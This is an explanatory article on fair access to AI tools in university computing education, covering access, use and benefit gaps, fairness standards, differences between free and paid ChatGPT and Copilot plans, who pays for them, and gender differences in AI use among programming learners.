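# Fair access to AI tools in computing education

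## What does fair access to AI tools mean in a computing course?

University students who learn to program now do much of their coursework with the help of AI. The companies that make the tools usually offer a free plan and one or more paid subscriptions with stronger models, extra features or higher usage limits. Two students with the same assignment can therefore have quite different help. Researchers who study fair access ask whether these differences, and differences in how students use the tools, leave some groups learning less than others. The groups are mostly those that education research usually compares: women and men, richer and poorer students, ethnic groups, students working in a second language, and disabled students.

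### What the tools do, and why computing is a special case

A student in a first university programming course (often called CS1) might have to write a program that reads a file of temperatures and reports the hottest day. A chatbot such as ChatGPT can explain the task, write the program, or work out why the student's attempt crashes. A code assistant such as GitHub Copilot works inside the editor and suggests the next lines as the student types. A coding agent carries out many steps with little human input. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes it as a loop in which a language model reads and writes files, runs commands and tests, and tries again until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition.

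Coding agents can take over even the parts of an assignment that teachers meant students to do themselves. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied 18 pairs of students who built whole applications with agents. The students were supposed to stay in control through written specifications of what the software should do, but the agents wrote 69% of those specifications, sometimes from a prompt of a few words.

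Students in every subject use AI, but in computing it can do nearly all of the set work, and has been able to for some time. *Beyond the Benefits* (Bernstein, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the harms of AI in computing education, reports that Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, scored about 78% on each of two introductory exams. GPT-4 later scored 99.5% and 94.4%. One lecturer quoted in the review said they had lost the ability to "confidently assess any work" that students handed in.

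AI tools are part of the subject in computing, so a ban is not the obvious answer it would be for a translation program in a French exam. In *Perspectives and potential issues in using artificial intelligence for computer science education*, Vepsäläinen and Juntunen (2025) describe language models as core coding tools and note that CS2023, the model curriculum from the Association for Computing Machinery, covers AI more extensively than any earlier edition. A student who never learns to work with these tools will lack a skill that employers may expect.

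Students also differ in prior preparation, the knowledge and programming experience they have before the course begins. Some have programmed for years and others have never written a line of code. This difference matters more with AI than without it, because it takes some knowledge of programming to see that a plausible program is wrong. Vepsäläinen and Juntunen relay the same concern, that experienced people are better able to judge what an AI tool produces and that beginners find it hard to improve their prompts.

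### Three gaps, and where they come from

Van Deursen and van Dijk recount that in the 1990s, researchers and policy makers began to speak of a "digital divide" between people who had information technology and people who did not. The term first referred to having computers, and later to having internet connections. The equivalent for AI tools is an *access gap*, a difference between groups in which tools they can use and how much they can use them.

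As more people went online, researchers learned less from counting connections. Hargittai (2002), in *Second-Level Digital Divide*, gave search tasks to a random sample of internet users in a suburban American county. All of them had access, but they differed greatly in whether they could find what they were looking for and how long they took. More experienced users did better, older users did worse, and gender explained little of the difference. Warschauer, Knobel and Stone (2004), in *Technology and Equity in Schooling*, found a similar pattern in Californian high schools. Richer and poorer schools had about the same number of computers per student, but the social settings in which students used them differed. A *use gap*, then, is a difference between groups in whether, how often and how they use the tools available to them.

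In *The Third-Level Digital Divide*, Van Deursen and Helsper (2015) studied what people gained from being online. People of higher social status benefited more because they achieved more with the internet, not because they used it more extensively. Helsper's university, LSE (2016), reported that disabled, retired and unemployed people and carers gained least. Among computing students, there is a corresponding *benefit gap* when two groups use the same tool to the same extent but one learns or achieves more.

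Warschauer and Matuchniak (2010), in *New Technology and Digital Worlds*, considered access, use and outcomes together for young people in the United States, and used unequal participation in computer science to show how the three intertwine. *Mapping the AI Divide in Undergraduate Education* (2025) adapts this scheme to AI, keeping access and use but replacing outcomes with "evaluation", which includes the ability to judge the quality of what an AI tool produces. This skill may well explain part of a benefit gap, but it is not the same as having learned more.

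### A simple model of the gaps

A little arithmetic shows how the gaps combine. Take the share of a group that has access to a tool, multiply it by the share of those people who use it, and multiply again by the average gain per user:

average gain of the group = share with access × share of those who use the tool × gain per user

Suppose that 90% of group A have access to a good tool, 80% of those with access use it, and each user gains 5 points on the final exam. In group B the figures are 60%, 70% and 3 points. These numbers are invented. Group A gains 3.6 points on average and group B gains 1.26, so the tool adds a gap of 2.34 points to any existing difference between the groups. The table shows how that gap changes when a university raises group B to group A's level on one or two of these factors.

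| Change for group B | Average gain of group B | Gap to group A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 0.7 × 3 = 1.26 | 2.34 |
| Same access | 0.9 × 0.7 × 3 = 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Same use | 0.6 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.44 | 2.16 |
| Same access and same use | 0.9 × 0.8 × 3 = 2.16 | 1.44 |
| Same gain per user | 0.6 × 0.7 × 5 = 2.10 | 1.50 |

In this example, equal access, which is what a university can buy, removes only about a quarter of the gap. With other numbers it could remove nearly all of it, so the example isn't evidence about real students. It does show why counting subscriptions isn't enough to determine whether access is fair.

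The gain per user can also be negative if students let the tool do the work and learn less than they would have without it. If each user in group B loses 2 points, the group loses an average of 0.84 points with 60% access and 1.26 points with 90% access. Closing the access gap would then harm the group.

The model treats access as yes or no, but a student on a free plan may have a weaker AI model for part of the evening and nothing after that. It assumes that new users will gain as much as existing users do, although people who have not yet taken up a tool may know the least about how to use it. It also assumes that the tool has no effect on people who do not use it, which is false wherever a teacher marks students against one another.

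### Three standards of fairness

A university could have perfect figures for every term in the model and still not know which gaps it has a duty to close. The word "equity", which people who write about education tend to use here, does not help much because it has several meanings. Levinson, Geron and Brighouse (2022), in *Conceptions of Educational Equity*, count at least five contrasting meanings in current use, among them equal resources and equal distributions of outcomes across populations. Brighouse (2022), in *Conceptions of Equity in Education*, criticizes a popular cartoon in which people of different heights stand on crates to watch a game. Its two panels are supposed to contrast equality with equity, but he objects that both depict equality, one of crates and the other of outcomes.

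Fair access to AI tools in a computing course can mean three different things. The first is that all students have the same tools. The second is that they have the same chance to learn, whatever tools that takes. The third, and most demanding, is that they have equal outcomes, at least on average between groups.

"The same chance" is the hardest of these to pin down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Educational Opportunity* uses Peter Westen's definition of an opportunity as a relation between a person and a goal, with obstacles in between that the person can overcome. Two people have equal opportunity when they face only the relevant obstacles. An entrance exam is a relevant obstacle to a university place, but racial discrimination is not. In a programming course, hard work is surely a relevant obstacle and the price of a subscription surely is not. People will disagree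 about prior preparation. A teacher may think it fair that a student who has programmed for five years gets a better mark than a classmate, but hesitate on hearing that the classmate's school offered no computing.

The standards conflict in the following invented case. A course has experienced students and beginners, and the university can provide either a coding agent or a guardrailed tutor, an AI teaching tool that gives hints and explanations but withholds full solutions. The agent helps the experienced students, but beginners who use it hand in finished programs and learn little. The teacher considers it fair for earlier experience to lead to higher marks.

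| What the course provides | Exam mark, experienced | Exam mark, beginners | Standard met |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent for everyone | 80 | 65 | Same tools |
| The agent for experienced students, the tutor for beginners | 80 | 74 | Same chance to learn |
| The tutor for beginners, nothing for experienced students | 74 | 74 | Equal outcomes |

Each arrangement meets one standard and fails the other two. Equal outcomes look least attractive here, since the university achieves them by taking a useful tool away from experienced students without helping any beginner, which philosophers call levelling down. But beginners get the lowest mark in the table when everyone has the same agent, even though that arrangement sounds the most neutral.

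Some philosophers would drop the comparison between groups and ask only whether every student gets enough, a view known as adequacy. If enough means an exam mark of 70, the only arrangement that fails is giving every student the agent. Whether adequacy is the right standard depends on what the education is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that education for the job market is a positional good, meaning that its worth to one person depends on how much others have. Understanding a program, however, is valuable no matter how many other people understand it. A computing degree is supposed to provide both the understanding and the job, so neither adequacy nor the comparison between groups is a sufficient standard on its own.

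### How to tell whether a student has learned

Any standard that refers to learning needs a measure of learning, and a working program is no longer one. The important distinction is between how well a student does with the AI tool (assisted performance) and without it (independent performance).

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) show experimentally that the two can differ. They had 54 computing students build a web version of a tic-tac-toe variant played on a five-by-five board. They randomly assigned each student either a coding agent that edited the code directly or a limited chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so that students using the chatbot had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered twelve questions about their own program without seeing it, except for snippets shown in some questions. Finally, they all had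 20 minutes to add features using only the limited chatbot.

The students with the agent built the game faster and more accurately but understood it much less well. The difference in comprehension was more than 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average), which is large by the usual conventions. The agent users did slightly better than the chatbot group on the added features, but they had started from better code, and the advantage reversed once Balepur and colleagues allowed for that. Among agent users, less skilled students handed in code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood it less, so a teacher who marked only the code would have missed the difference in understanding.

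This was a randomised trial, which makes its result stronger evidence than a comparison of students who chose their own tools. Students who choose an agent may be keener, busier or weaker to begin with, and any later difference in marks may reflect that. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in everything except the tool, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the tool.

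The trial supports a narrower conclusion than its headline suggests. Both conditions included AI, so the result doesn't show how the agent compares with no help at all. The result also applies only to people like the participants. More than two thirds of those recruited were postgraduates, and they averaged over five years of coding, so the experiment's "novices" were very different from beginners in an introductory course. They were also tested immediately after the task, and the results might be different after a semester of work with an agent.

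### Why subgroup results need care

Most questions about fairness are about subgroups, such as whether an AI tool helps women as much as men, or beginners as much as experts. Nobody can assign those traits at random, but a trial can still compare the tool's effect in one subgroup with its effect in another. The difference between the two effects is the benefit gap, which statisticians call an interaction. A significant effect for men and a non-significant one for women is not enough to show a gap, because the two effects may be almost the same size, with p-values on either side of the significance threshold.

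Interactions, where a tool's effect differs between subgroups, are hard to detect. In a trial split evenly between two tools and two subgroups, it takes about four times as many students to detect an interaction as to detect an overall effect of the same size. An even split of 54 students would leave only 13 or 14 for each combination of tool and subgroup. A null result from a trial that small is very weak evidence that the subgroups benefit equally.

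Testing many subgroups raises the risk of a false alarm, a difference that looks real but is due to chance. Researchers commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. At that threshold, testing one trait that makes no difference carries a 5% risk of a false alarm. With ten unrelated traits, the risk of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and with twenty it is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so ten tests would lower it to 0.5%. The correction also causes researchers to miss some real differences, so they do better to name in advance the one or two comparisons they care about.

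*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports an experiment in which students gained unequally from the same kind of tool. Skill in working with AI predicted who gained, while grades and earlier exam scores showed no meaningful interaction. However, testing three traits at the usual 5% threshold carries about a 14% risk of at least one false positive. Only a strong result survives correction for that risk, so the corrected figure is the one to look for.

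### What researchers and teachers have said so far

Researchers in computing education have worried about fairness from early on but have done little to measure it. Bernstein and colleagues searched three databases for work published between 2022 and July 2025, and from 1,677 papers kept 224 that discussed or demonstrated harms from generative AI in university computing courses. Concerns about equity appeared in 29% of these papers. That percentage applies only to papers selected for addressing harm, which made up 21% of the AI papers from 2024. The equity category also includes biased output and poor performance in some languages, as well as unequal access.

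Many of the harms in the review, across categories, lacked strong evidence. Bernstein and colleagues observed that authors often described a harm as something that might happen. Only 8.4% of the work on cheating and plagiarism, for instance, offered measured evidence, even though the reviewers counted surveys and interviews. On access, the reviewers found students who named subscription fees and inadequate devices as barriers, and lecturers whose departments could not afford licences. Showing that these obstacles lowered anyone's marks would take a different kind of study.

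Another 2025 review, *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI in Higher Computing Education* (Mak, Clear and colleagues), listed 45 papers on honesty and deception and seven on equity and access. According to the review, one of the seven drew a parallel with the digital divide of the 1990s, two found that some students used AI daily while many others had never tried it, and the rest dealt with languages other than English or with culturally relevant teaching material. None of the seven, as described there, compared students on paid plans with students on free ones. Policy makers seem to have given the issue more prominence. *The Global Landscape of Academic Guidelines for Generative AI* (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2024) surveyed national and international directives for education in general and found that unequal access was the third most frequent concern, after bias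 and privacy.

The fullest account of what computing teachers think is *Beyond the Hype* (Prather, Benario and colleagues, 2024), for which an international working group interviewed and surveyed educators in 2024. Many interviewees saw access as a matter of money, for students and for universities, since a wealthy university can provide a premium tool that a poorer one may not. Some doubted that all students had the habits of planning and self-checking needed to learn from an unrestricted chatbot. Others thought that students whose first language is not English would struggle with its long answers. One described students with motor impairments who dictate their prompts and fall behind their classmates because the software misrecognises their speech. A few mentioned remedies such as an institutional licence, a contract by which a university gives its members access to a service. Overall,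 they expected AI to widen existing inequalities. Their expectations deserve some weight because they are experienced, but nobody had tested them against results.

In the working group's survey, Prather and colleagues asked 76 educators whether their institution served a minority population, but 23 did not know, so the researchers dropped the comparison they had planned. They also calculated that a subscription at 20 dollars a month would come to nearly 1,000 dollars over a four-year degree. The educators seemed to expect students to manage with free versions, but the researchers did not ask whether they knew of any students who were paying.

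## What does paying for an AI tool buy a student, and who pays?

Whether students can manage with free versions, as those educators seemed to expect, depends on what the companies leave out, which changes every few months. ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot are useful examples because most students who use AI use ChatGPT, and GitHub built Copilot for programming.

### What separates free plans from paid ones

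A free ChatGPT account gets a weaker model than a Plus account. In October 2026, OpenAI put its Free plan and its cheapest subscription, Go, on GPT-6 Luna for ordinary chat, and Plus and the plans above it on GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) explained in August that Luna was the smallest model in the previous generation, GPT-5.6.

Free and paid plans no longer differ much in how much a student can chat. Free users get unlimited everyday text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. File uploads, data analysis and image creation each have their own usage limit. A student on the free plan can therefore keep asking questions about loops, but may run out of uploads while working on a data file.

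Plans also differ in their context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed 27,000 tokens for the free plan, or about 20,000 words. The user's own text could fill only about 12 pages of that, or roughly 600 lines of code at 50 lines a page, because the system's instructions and the model's working took up the rest. OpenAI has since replaced the model, so the current figure may be different.

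For computing students, the largest difference between plans is probably in coding agents. OpenAI includes its agent, Codex, in every plan, but *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* says that Free and Go don't include Codex Cloud, which runs tasks on the company's computers while the student's laptop is asleep. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* recommended the free plan for "quick coding tasks" and the $20 Plus plan for "a few focused coding sessions each week", so even Plus was not meant for daily work with an agent.

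Subscribers can send far fewer messages with a stronger model than with a weaker one. *Codex pricing*, a guide by the software vendor Morph, lists the limits for a Plus subscriber in each five-hour period: 5 to 45 messages with GPT-6 Astra, 15 to 160 with GPT-6.1 Sol, and 350 to 3,000 with GPT-6 Luna. The ranges are wide because some messages require much more work than others. OpenAI also sets weekly limits, which it does not publish.

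GitHub meters most Copilot use in credits. Its $10 monthly plan includes 1,500 credits and its $100 monthly plan includes 20,000, so students who can afford the largest plan also pay about a quarter less per credit. The table lists the main individual plans as of autumn 2026.

| Plan | Price per month | Models | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | $0 | GPT-6 Luna in chat | Codex with limits, no Codex Cloud |
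| ChatGPT Go | $8 | GPT-6 Luna in chat | Codex with limits, no Codex Cloud |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol in chat | Codex with higher limits, and Codex Cloud |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6 Sol in chat, GPT-6 Astra for the Pro reasoning option | Codex with the highest individual limits, and Codex Cloud |
| Copilot Student | $0 | Automatic selection only | A credit allowance of unstated size, no third-party agents |
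| Copilot Pro | $10 | A selection to choose from | 1,500 credits |
| Copilot Pro+ | $39 | Includes premium models | 7,000 credits |
| Copilot Max | $100 | Priority access to premium models | 20,000 credits |

### What students can get for nothing

GitHub still gives verified students Copilot for free, but it has made the student plan worse. In March 2026 it stopped letting students manually select Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4, according to PiunikaWeb's *GitHub Copilot student plan removes premium models like Claude Opus and Sonnet* (2026), and students complained online that the change came right before a hackathon.

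A second change affected all Copilot users. Previously, those who had used up their allowance could switch to a cheaper model. GitHub (2026) announced usage-based billing that spring and said it would end this fallback. Code completions, the suggestions that appear as a student types, do not use credits. A teacher who designed a spring course around the student plan would have seen the plan's terms change during the semester.

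OpenAI's student offers are temporary and cover fewer countries. In 2026, OpenAI gave students at eligible American institutions four free months of Plus (*ChatGPT Back to School offer for students*). *Issue 5* (2026) of its newsletter for educators lists a deadline of October 31 and says the offer was for students whose campus did not provide ChatGPT Edu, the university version. Even a student who claimed the offer on the last day will have to pay or return to the free plan around the start of March, midway through the spring semester.

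OpenAI has also offered students in the United States and Canada $100 in Codex credits, which expire after 12 months. CostBench's *Verified education offer* (2026) listed this in July as the company's current benefit for individual students and found no standing student discount on Plus. Morph lists GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and says credits convert at the same rates. A session in which the agent reads two million tokens of code and test output and writes 50,000 would cost $4.50, so the credits would cover 22 such sessions, or more if OpenAI charges less for text the model has already read. That could be plenty for one course project, but not for a whole degree.

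### One project on two plans

Maya and Tom are two invented students taking the same second-year course. Each has four weeks to build a web application for booking laboratory equipment. The application will grow to about 40 files and 4,000 lines of code. Maya has the free ChatGPT plan and Copilot Student, while Tom pays for ChatGPT Plus.

In the first week, Tom and Maya use chat to understand the brief and plan the database. Tom has the stronger model, which may catch a design mistake that Maya's misses, but no limit affects either of them, so she can ask as many follow-up questions as he can.

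In the second week, Maya pastes code into the chat and asks why a test fails. Her few hundred lines still fit in the conversation, but after a long exchange it reaches its limit and she has to start another. OpenAI may offer to carry over a summary, but warns that the summary can leave out earlier instructions. If it omits her rule that no two people may book the same microscope at once, the next piece of code may break that rule, and she has to notice the mistake.

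The difference becomes serious in the third week, when both of them start using Codex to add features across many files. Each message uses more of the allowance as the codebase grows and tasks get longer. When Maya reaches her limit, Codex may finish the step it is on, but she then has to either upgrade or wait for the reset. Tom reaches his limit later, if at all, and can buy extra credits without changing his plan.

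Maya can switch to Copilot. Her credits reset on the first of each month, and unused ones expire, according to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*. If her project is due on the 3rd, she has a nearly full allowance for the last days before the deadline, but if it's due on the 28th, she may have only code completions left. She can make her allowance last by giving the agent smaller tasks and writing more of the code herself, but this takes more time, and a student with a part-time job has less to spare.

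### Who pays

The most detailed figures on who pays come from two selective American colleges, and both sets are old for this market. For *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) surveyed 634 students at Middlebury College in Vermont between December 2024 and February 2025. More than 80% used AI, but only 11.4% of the users paid for it. Men and Asian students were more likely to pay, and Contractor and Reyes suggest that this may be because both groups also used AI more. A slightly larger share, 12.7%, used the paid version of ChatGPT, perhaps because some students shared an account that someone else paid for.

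The student-run *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found a much higher figure, 29.7% of AI users. It collected 326 responses in April 2024 and kept the 273 from students who correctly answered a trick question about alien abduction. Of those students, 239 used AI and 71 of them paid for it.

Sampling error, about 3 percentage points either way at Middlebury and 6 at Harvard, is unlikely to explain the difference between the colleges. Timing may account for some of it. When the Harvard students answered, only subscribers could use GPT-4, and free users had the much weaker GPT-3.5. OpenAI gave free users a better model that summer, so by winter the Middlebury students had less reason to pay. Computing students were also overrepresented in the Harvard sample.

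Only the Harvard survey has a proxy for income, which is whether students receive financial aid. Among AI users, 40% of those without aid paid for a tool, compared with 20% of those with partial or full aid. The groups were small (79 and 122 students), and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7 to 33 percentage points. Richer students were therefore probably more likely to pay, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The survey also doesn't establish that price was the reason, because students on aid might differ in their subjects or in how much they want to use AI.

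Some students may also have been paying for AI tools they could have used for free. Only 10% of students at Middlebury knew that the college gave them Microsoft Copilot, and Hirabayashi and colleagues mention that very few Harvard students knew of a university service that included GPT-4.

These surveys cover students of all subjects, so they don't show what share of programming students pay. They also mostly treat payment as a yes-or-no question. The highest option was "more than $40" a month at Middlebury and "over $50" at Harvard, but ChatGPT Pro now starts at $100 and goes up to $500. A student on Plus and a student on the largest Pro plan would both count as paying, though the second spends 25 times as much.

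### Whether paying helps

Students who pay for AI say they get more out of it. At Harvard, they were more than twice as likely as free users to consult AI instead of Wikipedia or a search engine, and almost three times as likely to say they went to office hours less often because of AI. Whether going less often is a benefit is debatable.

The closest evidence for computing comes from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, where Manikonda, Si and colleagues surveyed 118 undergraduate and graduate students in 12 AI-related courses in spring 2026 (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning*, 2026). They compared how students with premium access and students who used only free versions answered dozens of questions on a four-point scale, and corrected for the number of comparisons.

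Premium users more often said that AI saved them time, helped them when they were stuck and improved the quality of their work. The largest difference was in whether AI helped them complete tasks they did not yet have the expertise to do alone, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.46. Across all pairs of one premium user and one free user, this is the share in which the premium user gave the higher answer minus the share in which the free user did. If there were no ties, 0.46 would mean that the premium user gave the higher answer in 73% of pairs.

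That is a sizeable difference, but the question is about assisted performance. Manikonda and colleagues found no significant difference between premium and free users on the questions closer to learning, which were about whether AI had improved their learning, improved their grades or helped them retain the course material. With a sample of 118, the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

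Students who used several tools differed from single-tool users on more questions than premium users differed from free users. Those who used several tools reported better learning, retention and grades, but less confidence about completing tasks without AI. Students can use several tools without paying by opening free accounts with different companies, so the number of subscriptions is an incomplete measure of access.

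None of this shows that the paid plan caused the benefits. One problem is that students are reporting their own gains, and a tool that makes work easier can make them overestimate what they learned.

The second problem is that students choose whether to pay. Those who use AI most run into the limits most often, so they have the strongest reason to subscribe, and they would probably report large benefits on any plan. Suppose, as an invented example, that the paid plan has no effect. There are 100 heavy users who rate the benefit of AI at 3.5 out of 4, and 100 light users who rate it at 2.5. Half of the heavy users and a tenth of the light users pay. The average rating is then 3.33 among those who pay and 2.86 among those who don't, a gap of almost half a point that comes entirely from who chose to subscribe.

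At Rensselaer, Manikonda and colleagues found no significant difference in reported benefit between students who bought their own premium plan and students who got premium access from another source. If keenness alone explained the benefit, one might expect the buyers to report more. This is weak evidence that the plan itself contributes to the benefit. The comparison divides an already small group, and students with free premium access may have sought it out.

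A lottery would show whether a paid plan helps students learn. Researchers would invite students who want a paid plan, give it to a random half, leave the others on the free plan, and test everyone without AI at the end of the semester. They would need about 400 students in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which would be worth knowing about in a course. They would also have to count students in the group they were assigned to, even if some on the free plan later bought a subscription, because leaving those students out would reintroduce self-selection.

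### Whether the free plan is enough

Many people think paying for an AI tool matters less than it used to because free models have become so good. TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* (2026) concludes that many users may not need to pay at all. The argument is strong for an introductory programming course. The assigned programs are short, free text chat is unlimited, and even GPT-4, an older model, came close to full marks on introductory exams, which leaves a stronger model little room to do better on such tasks.

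An older comparison shows how quickly a gap between free and paid models can shrink. McGee and Sadler (2025) gave three versions of ChatGPT a 16-question statistics exam that seven first-year graduate students had taken in 2022. (The paper's title, *Maximizing Diver Score by Examining Discrepancies in Diver Competency and Judges' Marks*, is unrelated to its contents.) The students averaged 69.4. GPT-3.5, the free model until mid-2024, scored 41, and the paid GPT-4 scored 82. GPT-4o-mini, which replaced GPT-3.5 on the free plan, scored 72.

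OpenAI reduced the gap from 41 points to 10 by changing one model. On a 16-question exam, 10 points is less than two questions, which is too little to read much into. Some of the remaining gap probably came from features as much as from reasoning, because GPT-4o-mini could not accept the exam's images. All three models are now obsolete, and we can't infer from their scores how far GPT-6 Luna is behind GPT-6 Sol. But the scores do show that a free plan can go from failing an exam to beating the average student when a company changes its default model. A company can also withdraw some of what a plan offers, as happened with the Copilot student plan.

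The argument is much weaker for project courses, where students need an agent that can work through a whole codebase for weeks. Companies limit agent use far more tightly than chat, and an allowance for "quick coding tasks" would be a poor fit for such an assignment. A better free chat model does not solve this, because students still can't use agents enough. If a course expects students to use agents, it is hard to defend leaving them to find their own access.

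A student with more access doesn't necessarily learn more. When her allowance runs out, Maya has to read and write the code herself, and the result from Balepur and colleagues suggests she may understand her application better than Tom understands his. If instructors mark only the finished application, she is likely to lose marks because of her plan. If they also question students about their code, she could make up some of the difference.

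## Do women and men use AI differently when they learn to program?

Men at Middlebury were more likely than women to pay for AI, perhaps because they also used it more. Most surveys of the wider population also show men using AI more. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI*, by Otis, Cranney and colleagues, combined 18 studies covering more than 140,000 people and found that women used generative AI less almost everywhere. The first version, from October 2024, covered 16 studies and 100,000 people and had much the same result.

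Women used AI about 25% less than men on average, according to *When caution becomes a cost*, an article from Poznań University of Economics and Business. This is a relative figure, so where 60% of men use AI, one would expect about 45% of women to use it. In an experiment the article describes, 17,000 Kenyan entrepreneurs received the same access to ChatGPT and the same instructions, but women were still 13% less likely to use it, so unequal access can't fully explain the gap. Differences in occupation can't fully explain it either. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* covers 18,000 Danish workers and reports that, within a given occupation, the share who had used ChatGPT on the job was 16 points lower among women than among men.

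Sublime and Renna (2024) surveyed 395 people aged 13 to 25 in France and Italy for *Is ChatGPT Massively Used by Students Nowadays?* and found that male students used AI more often than female students, particularly for science.

Programming courses could still be an exception. Women who take them have chosen a technical subject and may feel differently about new software than other women do. A researcher on the combined analysis told Charter that the gap need not be "absolutely universal" and advised organisations to check whether they had one.

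### Whether they use it, and how often

The best evidence of no gender gap comes from Estonia. For *Understanding Generative AI Use in Programming MOOCs* (2027), Lepp surveyed people who took one of two open online beginner courses in 2025/26. In the shorter course, with 187 respondents, 76.6% of women and 74.0% of men had used AI at least once. In the longer one, with 182 respondents, the figures were 80.6% and 86.8%. Neither difference was significant. Among those who used AI, women reported using it slightly more often than men in both courses, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

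Lepp warns that this does not prove that women and men use AI equally. If we pool the two courses, 79% of the women and 81% of the men used AI, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7 points higher for women to 11 points higher for men. A gap as large as the Danish one is therefore unlikely among these learners, but a smaller one is quite possible. The learners were also unusual for a programming course, with an average age of about 38 and more than 70% women.

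Two other surveys found some evidence of a gap between women and men. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 scientists who program, nearly all of them in the United States. Few were professional programmers, and graduate students were the largest group. Women reported using AI for programming somewhat less often than men, by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. The evidence for this small difference is weak, because the direct comparison of women and men was significant (p = 0.021) but the overall test, which included non-binary respondents, was not (p = 0.069).

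The difference looks much larger among German teenagers. *Learning to Program Alongside AI* (Graßl, 2026) surveyed 84 students aged 16 to 19 at software workshops in summer 2025. All of them used AI for programming, but 48% of the boys used it daily, compared with 21% of the girls. Graßl gives no significance test for the gap. If all 54 boys and 30 girls answered the question, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7 to 47 percentage points, so the gap is probably real but could be modest.

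The studies disagree partly because the researchers asked different questions. Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, surveyed 595 students at NHH, a Norwegian business school, between November 2023 and April 2024. About 90% of the women and 97% of the men had used ChatGPT or a similar tool at least a few times, a gap of 7 points. But 60.7% of the women and 75.7% of the men used it occasionally or all the time, a gap of 15 points. Researchers who ask only whether students have ever used AI can miss most of a difference like this. The choice of question doesn't explain the Estonian result, though, because Lepp also asked about frequency.

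Experience of university may matter more. Most of the Norwegian gap came from a first-year course, in which only 34% of the women were regular users, compared with at least 85% of the women in later years. Graßl mentions an earlier study of programming in which male undergraduates used AI more than female ones, especially in their first year. If women start later and then catch up, teachers of introductory courses would see a gap that their colleagues in later courses would not.

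### What they use it for, and how they judge it

Students who use AI equally often may use it for different things. In *Engineering Students' Usage and Perceptions of GitHub Copilot in Open-Source Projects* (2026), Rani, Munnangi and colleagues gave students in an American software engineering course a week to add a feature to an existing program. Everyone saw a demonstration of Copilot's features and could use whichever they liked. Afterwards, 130 men and 47 women rated on a five-point scale how much they had used each feature and how useful it had been.

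Men used code generation, in which Copilot writes new code from a description, more than women did (4.01 against 3.63). Women used autofill, which completes a line the student has begun, more than men did (2.66 against 2.13), and found code explanations more useful (3.72 against 3.19). These differences were small, and code generation was among the features that both groups used most, so the results are weak evidence that women did more of the work themselves.

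The differences in autofill (p = 0.008) and code generation (p = 0.02) could also be false positives. Six features were each rated for use and for usefulness, which means at least twelve comparisons. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to about 0.004, and neither difference would meet it. Men also rated AI coding assistants as more useful overall (3.76 against 3.23, p = 0.002), and that difference would remain significant.

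The averages Rani and colleagues report for how useful women and men found autofill are probably a misprint. They are identical to the averages for how much each group used it, and they would put the class average for usefulness at about 2.27, not the reported 2.62.

O'Brien and colleagues found that men made up 72.7% of the scientists who mainly used a developer tool, such as GitHub Copilot or Cursor, and 50.9% of those who mainly used a general chatbot. Developer tools were also more popular with experienced programmers and in computing, so the difference may reflect who works in which field more than what women and men prefer.

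A laboratory study found hardly any differences between women and men. In *Toward Inclusive AI-Driven Development* (2026), Basha, Beschastnikh and colleagues had 19 women and 20 men complete two Python tasks, one with the AI code assistant Windsurf and one with the internet but no AI. They found no significant gender difference in correctness, completion time or mental effort. Women sent an average of 12.3 prompts and men 12.0, and AI wrote about 61% of the final code in both groups.

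With so few people, however, a true difference would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations to have the usual 80% chance of being detected. The correctness scores illustrate the problem, since among those using Windsurf, men passed more of the basic tests on the first task (80% against 57%) but women passed more on the second (58% against 43%). Basha and colleagues also excluded anyone who had never used an AI code assistant, and required everyone to use one for half of the session. Their study therefore compares women and men who are already using the same tool, and can't be used to determine whether they would choose to use it.

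The table sets out the main comparisons of women and men in the five studies of people who program.

| Study | Whether they use AI | How often or how much | For what, or with which tool | How they judge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lepp | No significant difference | No significant difference | – | – |
| O'Brien and colleagues | – | Women slightly less, borderline | Users of developer tools mostly men | – |
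| Graßl | All used it | More boys used it daily | Boys more likely to ask AI before a teammate | No significant difference in trust |
| Rani and colleagues | All used it | – | Men more code generation, women more autofill | Men rated AI assistants more useful |
| Basha and colleagues | Required for one task | No significant difference | – | No significant difference in mental effort |

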